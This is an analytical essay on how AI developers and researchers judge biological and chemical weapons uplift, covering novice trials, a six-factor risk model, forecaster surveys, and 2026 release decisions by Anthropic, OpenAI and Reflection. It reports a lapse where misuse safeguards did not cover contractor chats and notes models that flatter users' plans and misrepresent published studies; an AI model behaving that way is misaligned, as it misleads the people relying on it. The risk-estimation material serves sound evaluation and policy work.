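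A null result generally goes out of date sooner than a positive one. If a 2025 model helped novices, later models probably help them too, because developers rarely make their models worse at biology. A finding that the model didn't help is much weaker evidence about later models.

METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the benchmarks that developers run on every release. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The scheme assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards later if a trial finds a problem. It would not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

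### A large effect on written tasks

The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier of 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues is less impressive given the scores behind it. Novices answered about 5 percent of questions correctly without models and still only about 17 percent with them.

How alarming this is depends on how the problems relate to an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had to solve five such problems in a row and that success at each was independent. The chance of solving all five would rise more than 400-fold, from about 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 7,000, but nearly everyone would still fail. Someone worried about small groups with few specialists would focus on the 1 in 7,000 chance, while someone worried about millions of users would focus on the 400-fold increase.

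The large effect also has several possible explanations. The models may have made novices more capable, or novices may simply have passed on the models' answers. Passing on answers is enough for an attacker whose only problem is missing information, but much less useful once something unexpected happens at the bench. The control group may also have tried less hard. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and most people who did the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that participants' expectations could have biased the results.

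Even a perfectly measured gain on written tasks is weak evidence that a model would help in a laboratory, because written tasks require no manual skill. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20 percent probability that a model would substantially help novices in a laboratory. If it would, the chance of a large gain on written tasks is 95 percent. If it wouldn't, the chance is still 80 percent. Seeing a large gain therefore raises the evaluator's probability only to about 23 percent, while not seeing one lowers it to about 6 percent. With these invented numbers, a written trial is much better at ruling out laboratory help than at establishing it.

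### A saturated benchmark

METR's essay explains that benchmarks provided that kind of negative evidence when models still scored below experts. Now a model is almost certain to score highly whether or not it would help an attacker, so a high score is little evidence either way. A saturated test can still be informative about a small or specialised model that fails it.

An Amazon study shows how a test that everyone passes can differ from a comparison between people. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers set their criteria before collecting data.

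The model met one criterion if specialists judged its instruction to be at expert level in at least 10 percent of the plans that people made with it. It did so in every area, with 19 percent in biology and 69 percent in chemistry. It also met a criterion for giving technical instructions, which a keyword search found in at least 96 percent of cases. Yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift over public tools, as the researchers defined it. An evaluator who relied on the quality of the instruction would have flagged all four areas. Gupta and colleagues describe expert-level instruction as a baseline capability.

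Their definition of material uplift was strict, however. A gain had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and be at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they revised an earlier plan with it. If a real gain had an 80 percent chance of appearing in each comparison, independently, it would appear in both only 64 percent of the time. The biological result is therefore evidence against a large and consistent improvement in written plans, and weaker evidence against a smaller one. Using the model to revise the chemical plans, for example, improved their operational side, but not enough to meet the definition.

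### Questions to ask of any result

- What is the theory of how an attack would happen, and would a rival theory have predicted the same result?
- How large an effect would the study probably have missed, and would an effect of that size matter?
- At which step did people fail, and did people without the model fail at the same step?
- How well did participants use the model, and could a patient attacker learn to use it better?
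- Which models did the researchers test, and has anybody checked whether current ones still make the mistakes that mattered?
- Which finding would have changed the evaluator's mind, and by how much?

It is hard to say honestly what result one expected after seeing the outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to forecast the results of the laboratory trial before they knew them. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of people with models would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent.

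The forecasters also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This drop can't be attributed entirely to the trial, since the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then.

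Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a repeat of the trial in 2026 could change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25 percent of people with models succeeded and only 5 percent of those without them, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. That result would surprise the forecasters, whose median prediction for people with models was a success rate of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

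## Converting a capability result into an estimate of risk

Parry and colleagues' forecasters went straight from a trial result to the probability of an outbreak. Righetti divides that jump into six estimates, so that someone who dislikes the answer can say which estimate they would change. His model covers lone attackers who try to start an epidemic with a known virus, and it multiplies the estimates together:

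expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could make the virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles of a real attempt.
- R is the share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of effort.
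- E is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- D is the average number of deaths if it does.

He estimates these for biology PhDs with laboratory training, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The number after an arrow in the table is his estimate for a world where AI has become much more helpful.

| Estimate | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
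|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would get past the obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: average deaths | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The summary table in Righetti's report labels O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the wrong way round. The body of the report defines O as a success rate and gives PhDs the higher figure because they have more plausible reasons for ordering materials. Anyone who takes the label literally will get an estimate of about 2.4 percent a year for the world with more helpful AI, instead of 1.4 percent.

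### Where the estimates come from

The evidence is best for the number of people and the number of deaths. Righetti starts with US degree statistics, counts the graduating classes still of working age, removes people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. For deaths, he uses records of natural epidemics, some going back to 1600. The average depends heavily on a few enormous epidemics. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but this falls to 0.4 to 1.1 million without epidemics that killed more than 100 million people.

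Experts disagree most about who could do the laboratory work. The only explicit earlier estimate he found came from 12 experts, who gave highly skilled people a 55 to 75 percent chance of succeeding and novices 0 to 5 percent. A survey of specialists and forecasters implied about 11 percent for PhDs and 1 percent for science graduates. He settled on 20 percent for PhDs and 1 percent for science graduates.

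These percentages allow for people giving up. Using past bomb plots, other terrorist cases and the survey, Righetti estimates that of every hundred people who spend a month on such a project, 32 would last three months and 8 would last a year. (As a check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.)

He estimates the effect of practical obstacles by looking at other difficult crimes. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 45 percent succeeded. Of 48 individuals who sought biological weapons, 10 succeeded. He then adjusts his estimate upwards, because people who can manage the laboratory work are probably more capable than most would-be terrorists.

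He calculates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three guesses. He gives a 40 percent chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. That makes 16 percent, which he rounds to 20. He based these guesses mostly on private conversations with experts and leaves out the details because they could help an attacker, so readers can't check this estimate as they can the others.

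### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti specifies in advance which results would justify moving from the left-hand numbers to the right-hand ones. One is a trial in which the share of science graduates who make a virus of moderate complexity is 10 percentage points higher with the latest AI models than in a control group, which has the internet and AI models no better than those of 2023. He imagines 100 participants with three months, $100,000 and a financial reward for success. The other is a planning trial in which a panel appointed by the US national security community gives plans written with AI an average of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", on the scale from the 2023 RAND study.

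Nobody has reported such a laboratory result, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no benefit on its core sequence.

The table shows the results of multiplying the inputs by hand. For example, the result for science graduates today is 20 million × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.03 per million × 0.2, or about 0.04 percent a year.

| Group | Yearly chance of an epidemic now | After both results | Share of the increase |
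|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% | 10% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 0.87% | 69% |
| Other people | 0.01% | 0.26% | 21% |
| Total | 0.17% | 1.38% | 100% |

Righetti's own figures are 0.15 and 1.05 percent. They are medians from 100,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, so they may differ from the product of rounded inputs. His detailed tables also list O as 26 percent rather than 33 percent for everyone without a PhD, and using 26 percent lowers the hand-calculated results to 0.16 and 1.1 percent.

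Today most of the risk comes from PhDs, who are few but much more able and more likely to try. After the two results, most of it comes from science graduates. This shift is the main reason in the model for testing novices, though it depends on AI helping them as much as the trial would suggest.

The gap between the hand calculation and the simulation is larger for deaths. Multiplying by hand gives about 4,300 expected deaths a year now and 34,000 afterwards, while Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000. His figures are again medians, but "expected deaths" normally means the average, which would be higher because the distribution is heavily skewed by a small chance of a huge number of deaths. If his simulated results are roughly log-normal, the averages are about four times the medians, or around 8,000 and 58,000. The average is the right figure for weighing the cost of safeguards against the harm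 they prevent.

He also considers a model that helps people find new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only a little further, to 1.3 percent, but he raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, and the median estimate of expected deaths reaches 52,000 a year.

### How much the trial itself contributes

Only about a third of the increase follows directly from the laboratory trial. If science graduates' ability rises from 1 to 11 percent and nothing else changes, the total goes from 0.17 to 0.57 percent. Righetti also assumes that AI would double PhDs' ability and raise other people's tenfold, although the trial would include neither group, and this takes the total to 0.81 percent. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that twice as many people without PhDs would try once they heard that AI made success more likely.

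These guesses are reasonable, since a model that greatly improved the abilities of science graduates would probably help other people at least a little. But if a developer ran the trial and reported a rise to 1.4 percent, that figure would be based mostly on guesses.

The planning trial has no visible effect on the calculation because he leaves O unchanged. Better planning help should raise O. But AI would also enable many more science graduates to make a virus, and they would be less capable than the few who could do so today and make more mistakes, which should lower O. He assumes that the two effects roughly cancel. By the same logic, a model that helped with laboratory work but not with planning would lower O.

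Adding the trial's 10 points directly to L is also a problem, because the participants are paid to keep going for three months, whereas Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers would last that long. If only those people gained, and they gained 10 points, science graduates as a whole would gain about 3 points, and the total would be around 0.84 percent instead of 1.38. For the whole group to gain 10 points, those who last three months would have to gain about 31. People who worked for a year might well gain that much, but they are only 8 percent of the group. Righetti points out that AI would have to help people who give up after three to six months, but he doesn't apply this to the trial result in the headline scenario.

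A trial of this size would also measure the gain imprecisely. With 50 people in each group and success rates of 1 and 11 percent, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points. At the two ends of that interval, the model gives a total risk of about 0.7 and 2.1 percent. He asks readers to assume that a second research team has replicated the result, which would reduce this imprecision.

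Evaluation results often fall short of the trigger. Because the risk model only multiplies its parameters, each extra percentage point of ability among science graduates adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk, as long as nobody becomes more willing to try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* proposes a more general method, in which the same experts estimate every parameter at several levels of language model ability, so that an evaluator can look up the risk for whatever level a new model reaches. This avoids a sudden jump at one threshold but requires many more expert guesses.

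### How many people would try

The model is most sensitive to the number of people who would try, which is also the number researchers know least about. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 per million PhDs would try each year, and between 0.003 and 0.3 per million science graduates. If the true rate for every group is ten times lower than his estimate, the yearly risk after both results is about 0.14 percent, which is less than his estimate of today's risk. If the rates are ten times higher, the yearly risk is roughly 14 percent.

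The relative increase depends much less on assumptions about willingness. Changing everybody's willingness by the same factor changes the risk before and after AI in the same proportion, so the risk still rises about eightfold. A reader who thinks the estimate greatly exaggerates the number of terrorists can therefore accept that AI would multiply the risk and still think the risk is small.

His sources for R differ widely. From case studies, he counts about two science graduates in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to, and derives a rate of 0.01 per million a year. He gets about 0.1 from publicly listed attempts to assassinate US presidents, counting 32 attempts in 400 million person-years. That rate depends heavily on the denominator, since the same 32 attempts spread over the whole US population since 1945, almost 20 billion person-years, would give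 a rate nearly fifty times lower. The specialists and forecasters in the survey went as high as 100 per million for PhDs, though Righetti suspects that some of them misread the question.

If 0.03 per million applied to all 20 million science graduates, including those with no chance of success, about 18 of them would make a serious attempt every 30 years, nine times as many as he found in the case studies. He argues that public records miss many attempts, because police don't publicise every plot they stop and people who give up leave no trace. Some experts told him that the true number of US attempts with one toxin was more than thirty times the public count. The comparison suggests that 0.03 is more likely too high than too low unless most attempts go unrecorded, but it doesn't refute his estimate. Intelligence agencies may be better able to settle this than outside researchers.

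Ability and willingness also reinforce each other. In the simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only science graduates' ability is raised, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness is raised, to one per million. Raising both takes it above 100,000. The effect Sandbrink described, in which AI draws in people who would not otherwise have tried, could therefore matter a great deal.

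### The reviewers

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to go through the model in March and April 2025 and give their own estimates. Their combined medians were a yearly risk of 0.1 percent at the time, with 2,000 expected deaths, and 0.6 percent after both results, with 8,000 expected deaths.

This is probably weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning before they gave theirs, and people tend to stay close to numbers they have seen. He chose specialists with differing published views, which helps, and on some parameters individual reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap.

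Several reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, partly because they tend to be better off, while two thought the opposite. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for someone working alone, and another thought AI would matter even more than others believed. Five doubted that O was a useful parameter or saw little reason to change it, and one said that laboratory and practical success were too intertwined to estimate separately.

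The estimates become more uncertain as they move away from things people can count. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of a thousand for deaths. Righetti's own 90 percent ranges are about as wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent for today's yearly risk and 0.15 to 13 percent for the risk after both results.

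These two ranges overlap a good deal, but most of their width comes from things that are equally unknown in both cases, such as how many people want to start an epidemic. In any single simulation where today's risk is high, the later risk is presumably higher still, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

### Asking forecasters directly

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people to estimate the final probability directly rather than the parameters. Its July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, presented specialists and superforecasters with thirteen possible AI capabilities. A later institute survey by Parry and colleagues used the laboratory trial instead.

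| Estimate | Event | Starting point | If AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% after both trial results |
| His 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% after both trial results |
| Specialists in the 2025 study | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test |
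| Parry and colleagues | Any human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.3% if half the participants in a future trial succeed |

The estimates are closer than one might expect, given how little anybody knows, but they aren't independent, because Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study and used its answers to estimate several of his parameters. They also cover different events. The institute's two surveys include laboratory accidents and attacks by groups and states, which should make their numbers higher than his, but their death threshold is ten times as high, which should make them lower.

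AI has since reached one of the capabilities in the 2025 study, which casts some doubt on the forecasts. Most specialists thought AI would not match a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the specialists were right about how this would affect the risk, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5 percent. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked a new panel some months later, the median estimate was still 0.3 percent.

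Both numbers could be defensible, because different people answered and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much a striking future result will change their minds. Anyone who sets a threshold from such conditional forecasts should probably expect the real change to be smaller.

Parry and colleagues' panel learned something from the trial. Before it, the middle half of the panel's estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent. Afterwards the range was much narrower, although the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. They lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, which suggests that they never thought novices accounted for most of the risk.

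The 2025 study also asked specialists about safeguards, which Righetti's headline figures leave out. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent with protections against misuse on the leading models, no public release of those models' weights, and a legal requirement that gene synthesis companies screen customers and orders. The specialists expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

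*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests including this by multiplying the harm a model adds by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a developer's public service, lower for one that only approved users can reach, and possibly above 1 for one that anyone can download and alter. If a restricted release had a factor of 0.1, the 12,000 deaths a year that separate Righetti's two scenarios would become 1,200. But nobody has measured these factors, and the ones Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks are their own guesses.

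### The case against such numbers

People argued about this kind of calculation long before language models existed. The US Department of Homeland Security completed an elaborate assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006. The National Research Council's 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, found mathematical and statistical mistakes in the assessment, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems with how it represented terrorists.

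Righetti's model is simple enough to work through with a calculator, so it avoids the excess of detail. The objection about terrorists is harder to answer. The department had asked experts to estimate the probabilities of terrorists' decisions, much as an engineer estimates how often a valve will fail, but terrorists look for the weakest part of the system. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox also objected that attackers adapt, in a 2011 paper on how probabilistic risk assessment can mislead terrorism risk analysis.

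Suppose a developer adds safeguards that make its language model useless for laboratory advice. In the six-part model, L falls and the risk falls with it. In reality, some attackers would switch to another company's language model, some would turn to explosives, and some would give up. The benefit depends on how many do each, which a fixed value for R can't account for. The six-part model partly addresses this by letting willingness rise as the work gets easier, but its author chose the factor of two himself.

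The lack of feedback is at least as serious a problem. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right. On Righetti's figures, a decade without an epidemic is 98.5 percent likely today and would still be 90 percent likely after both results, so such a decade would barely test either estimate. He acknowledges the problem and notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

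A forecaster's good record on other questions helps only a little in judging their forecasts of catastrophe. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of a biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's view of catastrophes. Superforecasters did predict the laboratory trial better, with medians of 8 percent for the control group and 16 percent for people with models, but that was one trial with a noisy result.

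Multiplying many estimates can also make a risk look too small. Righetti warned his reviewers to allow for the correlation between steps, and not to shy away from giving a single step a very high probability. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker may have several routes through one step. If there are n independent routes with chances r₁ to rₙ, the chance of getting through is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

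so three routes with a 10 percent chance each give 27 percent. An evaluator who considered only one route would be too low by almost a factor of three.

Some researchers conclude that it is too early to estimate the risk numerically. Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to propose a common threshold for cyberattacks, then tried the same method on biology but stopped because they thought there was too little evidence. This was partly because most tests cover the early stages, where information matters most, and few cover the later physical ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management (2025)*, a survey of the field, describes attempts to quantify AI risk, including Righetti's, as "nascent and diverse".

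### Deciding without a number

The usual reply is that developers make assumptions about risk even if they refuse to write down a number. A developer who releases a model with light safeguards has in effect assumed that few people would misuse it, that they would fail, or that the harm would be limited, while one who blocks most biology questions has made different assumptions. Writing down the six estimates at least lets a critic argue that a specific one, such as R, is too low, instead of calling the developer reckless.

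This is a better reason to write the estimates down than to trust their product, and how much the product's reliability matters depends on the decision. Righetti values a death at $8.75 million, following US government practice, so 12,000 additional deaths a year come to about $100 billion. If he is far too pessimistic and the true figure is 1,000 deaths a year, the loss would still be almost $9 billion. Safeguards that cost society $1 billion a year and removed most of that risk would be well worth having, even if the argument about R remained unsettled.

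Suppose the safeguards would also block so much legitimate research that they cost $50 billion a year. They would be worth that cost if the estimate is 12,000 deaths, but not if it is 1,000. Both figures are well within the range of reasonable opinion, so the model isn't enough to make the decision here. It shows only that the decision depends largely on how many people would try.

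## Reaching and reporting the release judgment

Anthropic's chemical and biological judgments of 2026 show how a developer gets from test results to a release decision. The company rated the risk from its models in February, revised that rating in August, and judged Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its reasoning is based partly on measurements, partly on the opinions of a few experts, and partly on assumptions that no test of a model could check.

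### The February ratings

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. The two ratings were based on different things, which helps explain why the risk was rated higher for new weapons even though they are harder to make. For known weapons, Anthropic relied on its safeguards because it did not know whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could significantly help a novice make one. For new weapons, it relied on the model not being capable enough, because the safeguards did not yet cover every relevant use.

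Some of the most important evidence about known weapons for Opus 4.6 came from an older model, Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had not repeated its acquisition trial or its red-teaming on those weapons. Anthropic saves the expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it has to decide whether weaker protections are enough. This is a sensible use of money because the best models get the stronger protections anyway, but it means nobody has measured how much the best models help people.

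In the Opus 4 trial, people with the model scored 63 percent on their plans, plus or minus 13 points, and the control group scored 25 percent. The ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had chosen. But a score of 70 percent, which is well within the margin, would have reached the threshold, so the trial couldn't establish whether the true ratio was above or below it.

The evidence about new weapons was mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 61.5 percent on a set of difficult data-analysis problems in biology, compared with 57.3 percent for people, and it crossed the upper threshold on three of six computational tasks involving pathogens. But when biologists used it to plan a difficult virology task, their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, about three times as many as Anthropic required to rule the capability out. Red-teamers found the model useful for fast, broad research but poor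 at producing original ideas. Anthropic gave more weight to the plans and the red-teamers' findings than to the computational tests.

The rating for known weapons also assumed that an attacker without expertise would need the model's help for weeks or months. Anthropic said it could not be confident of this, and that its safeguards would offer less assurance if a short conversation were enough. Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could matter a lot, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems.

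### The August revision

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that its biological safeguards had not covered contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

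The models were the same ones Anthropic had assessed in February, and all the trial and benchmark results still stood. The company had learned only that more people could use the models without the safeguards than it had thought. It had to change the rating for known weapons because that rating depended on the safeguards, and even perfect capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed for signs of misuse. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that no contractor used the access for a serious project, as long as Sonnet 5 seldom misses a harmful conversation.

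Righetti's estimates also suggest that the contractors themselves added little risk. If all 50,000 had been biology PhDs and as likely to attempt an attack as he assumes, there would have been about one attempt every 67 years. Attempts could be more frequent than that, because someone who took the job for the access would not be a typical contractor. The stronger reason for the revision was that, after the discovery, Anthropic saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company still rated the risk "low" in September, months after it had closed the gap.

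It is hard to say how large this change was because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. If "very low" means a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and "low" means 1 in 1,000, Anthropic raised its estimate tenfold. Under other definitions, Anthropic might have raised it by 50%.

Anthropic did give numbers for new weapons in August, as relayed by Mowshowitz. It put the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. The overall figures Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors.

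He thinks the estimated chance of an attempt is too low, since Anthropic believes that secret weapons programmes exist. If two programmes were certain to be trying, the estimates for the other two steps would give an overall chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25 per decade. That range is probably too high, because a secret programme may not be aiming for anything worse than Covid-19. Tests of a model are relevant mainly to the middle step, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Whether anyone makes an attempt or uses the result is a question for people who study states and terrorists.

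### The case for and against CB-2 in September

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives two slightly different judgments of the model's capabilities relating to known weapons. The summary says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, while the detailed section says that it "may cross" the threshold and that Anthropic is treating it conservatively. The second wording fits the evidence better. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. These scores don't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. But Anthropic didn't need to determine whether the model has the capability or only might have it, because the protections are the same in both cases.

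It was harder to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace one of the few leading specialists in designing new weapons, which is roughly what CB-2 means. Two computational tests suggested considerable ability. In one, the model studied measurements of some RNA sequences and then designed better ones. It outperformed three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the same test, all from the top of the American job market for this work. Given more time and reports of earlier attempts, it improved on every measure. In the other, it predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and beat a basic use of a specialised protein model.

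Anthropic calls both abilities "necessary but insufficient" for designing something new. This is reasonable, because neither test includes the months of experiments that would follow. But it means the model could pass every test of this kind without crossing the threshold.

The verdict therefore depended on the opinions of red-teamers, who scored the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, and another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

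With only three chemists, the choice between median and average matters, since their median is 3 and their average is 2. The automated tests were all biological, so the chemical half of the verdict depends heavily on these chemists' opinions.

One exercise came close to testing CB-2 as worded, and its result was the least reassuring. Five biologists with PhDs, each teamed with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. These two teams scored slightly higher than the others, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise,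 and Anthropic agreed.

This sounds a lot like a model standing in for a specialist, but there are good reasons not to read it that way. Five teams is a very small sample, a plan may not work, and a specialist in plant disease need not be one of the best in the world. Every team used the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how much of the gap it closed, although seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without it. But Anthropic did not state what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, so it is hard to know what result would have been worrying.

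Anthropic gave four weaknesses as its reasons for deciding that Mythos 5.1 fell short:

- It rarely had original ideas.
- It went along with whatever approach the user suggested and made optimistic plans.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found.
- It gave confident estimates that it could not support, and plans that ignored limits such as the available staff.

The first two had already disqualified Mythos 5, and the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 added the others. They are real weaknesses in a substitute for a leading specialist. It is less clear whether they would stop a well-funded team, because the team in the CB-2 threat model includes recent PhDs who could supply some of the judgement and check the citations.

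The red-teamers also used an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, so the experts may have judged a slightly worse assistant than the one it released. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and still considers the findings relevant, but says that the possible difference modestly lowers its confidence.

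| Step in the argument about Mythos 5.1 | Main basis | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| It beats experts on written virology questions | Measurement | Evidence that it had seen the questions |
| It could significantly help a novice make a known weapon | Assumption, made as a precaution | A laboratory trial of current models |
| It matches strong candidates at some design work on a computer | Measurement | A longer or more realistic task |
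| It lacks original ideas and good strategic judgement | Expert opinion | More experts, or more skilled prompting |
| It therefore can't replace a leading specialist | Expert opinion and assumption | Recent PhDs who match a specialist by using it |
| The shortage of specialists is what prevents new weapons | Assumption | Evidence that organisation or materials are the real barrier |
| The safeguards cover everyone they are supposed to | Assumption, until somebody checks | Another discovery like the one in August |

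The September verdict on Mythos 5.1 also depended on the June verdict on Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic had called its decision that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it mainly asked whether Mythos 5.1 had overcome the weaknesses of Mythos 5, so a mistake in June would probably have carried over. In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. Higher scores on the automated tests would probably not have changed that, because under Anthropic's September reasoning a model could score high and still fall short of CB-2.

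OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6.2. It already treats the model as High, so better scores on the tests for novices would not have led to a new designation. To judge whether the model reached the Critical level, it relied on exploratory tests and on the two pandemic scientists who had found the model weak at producing novel ideas. Both companies treated originality as a sign that a model could help with new weapons, and relied on a few people to recognise it. This arrangement is fragile because experts can disagree about what counts as original, and a dangerous project might need only a clever combination of existing work.

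### Marginal risk and the Beam trial

An open-weight model is a harder case because its developer can't restrict who uses it once people have downloaded it. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the marginal-risk argument that Beam adds nothing material to what people can already do with other open models. The company rates Beam's effect on biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning it neither shifts the balance between attack and defence nor expands the threat compared with similar open models.

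This argument has considerable merit. Someone who can already download Kimi K3, a capable Chinese model, gains little from a second model that is no better. Keeping Beam private would mostly have deprived legitimate users of it.

Reflection's benchmarks partly support the claim. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models, and Beam came eighth on everyday laboratory methods, eighth on scarce specialist knowledge and eleventh on two tasks involving DNA design. But it tied for third on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test and came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 61 percent. Its lead was small, since the next four models were within a point, but a model that ranks first on knowledge of the most worrying pathogens does not quite fit the description of an ordinary member of the field.

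Reflection also says that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many models in its class. This benefits most users, but it could also give more attackers access to the same ability, an effect that comparing the models' scores doesn't measure.

The company then ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and they could use no other sources. Each person had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a known pandemic virus, and an expert graded the plans against 14 requirements. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1.

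Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and that the study was small, covered one virus and involved no laboratory work. But it still writes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this claim because it had no comparison group without a model.

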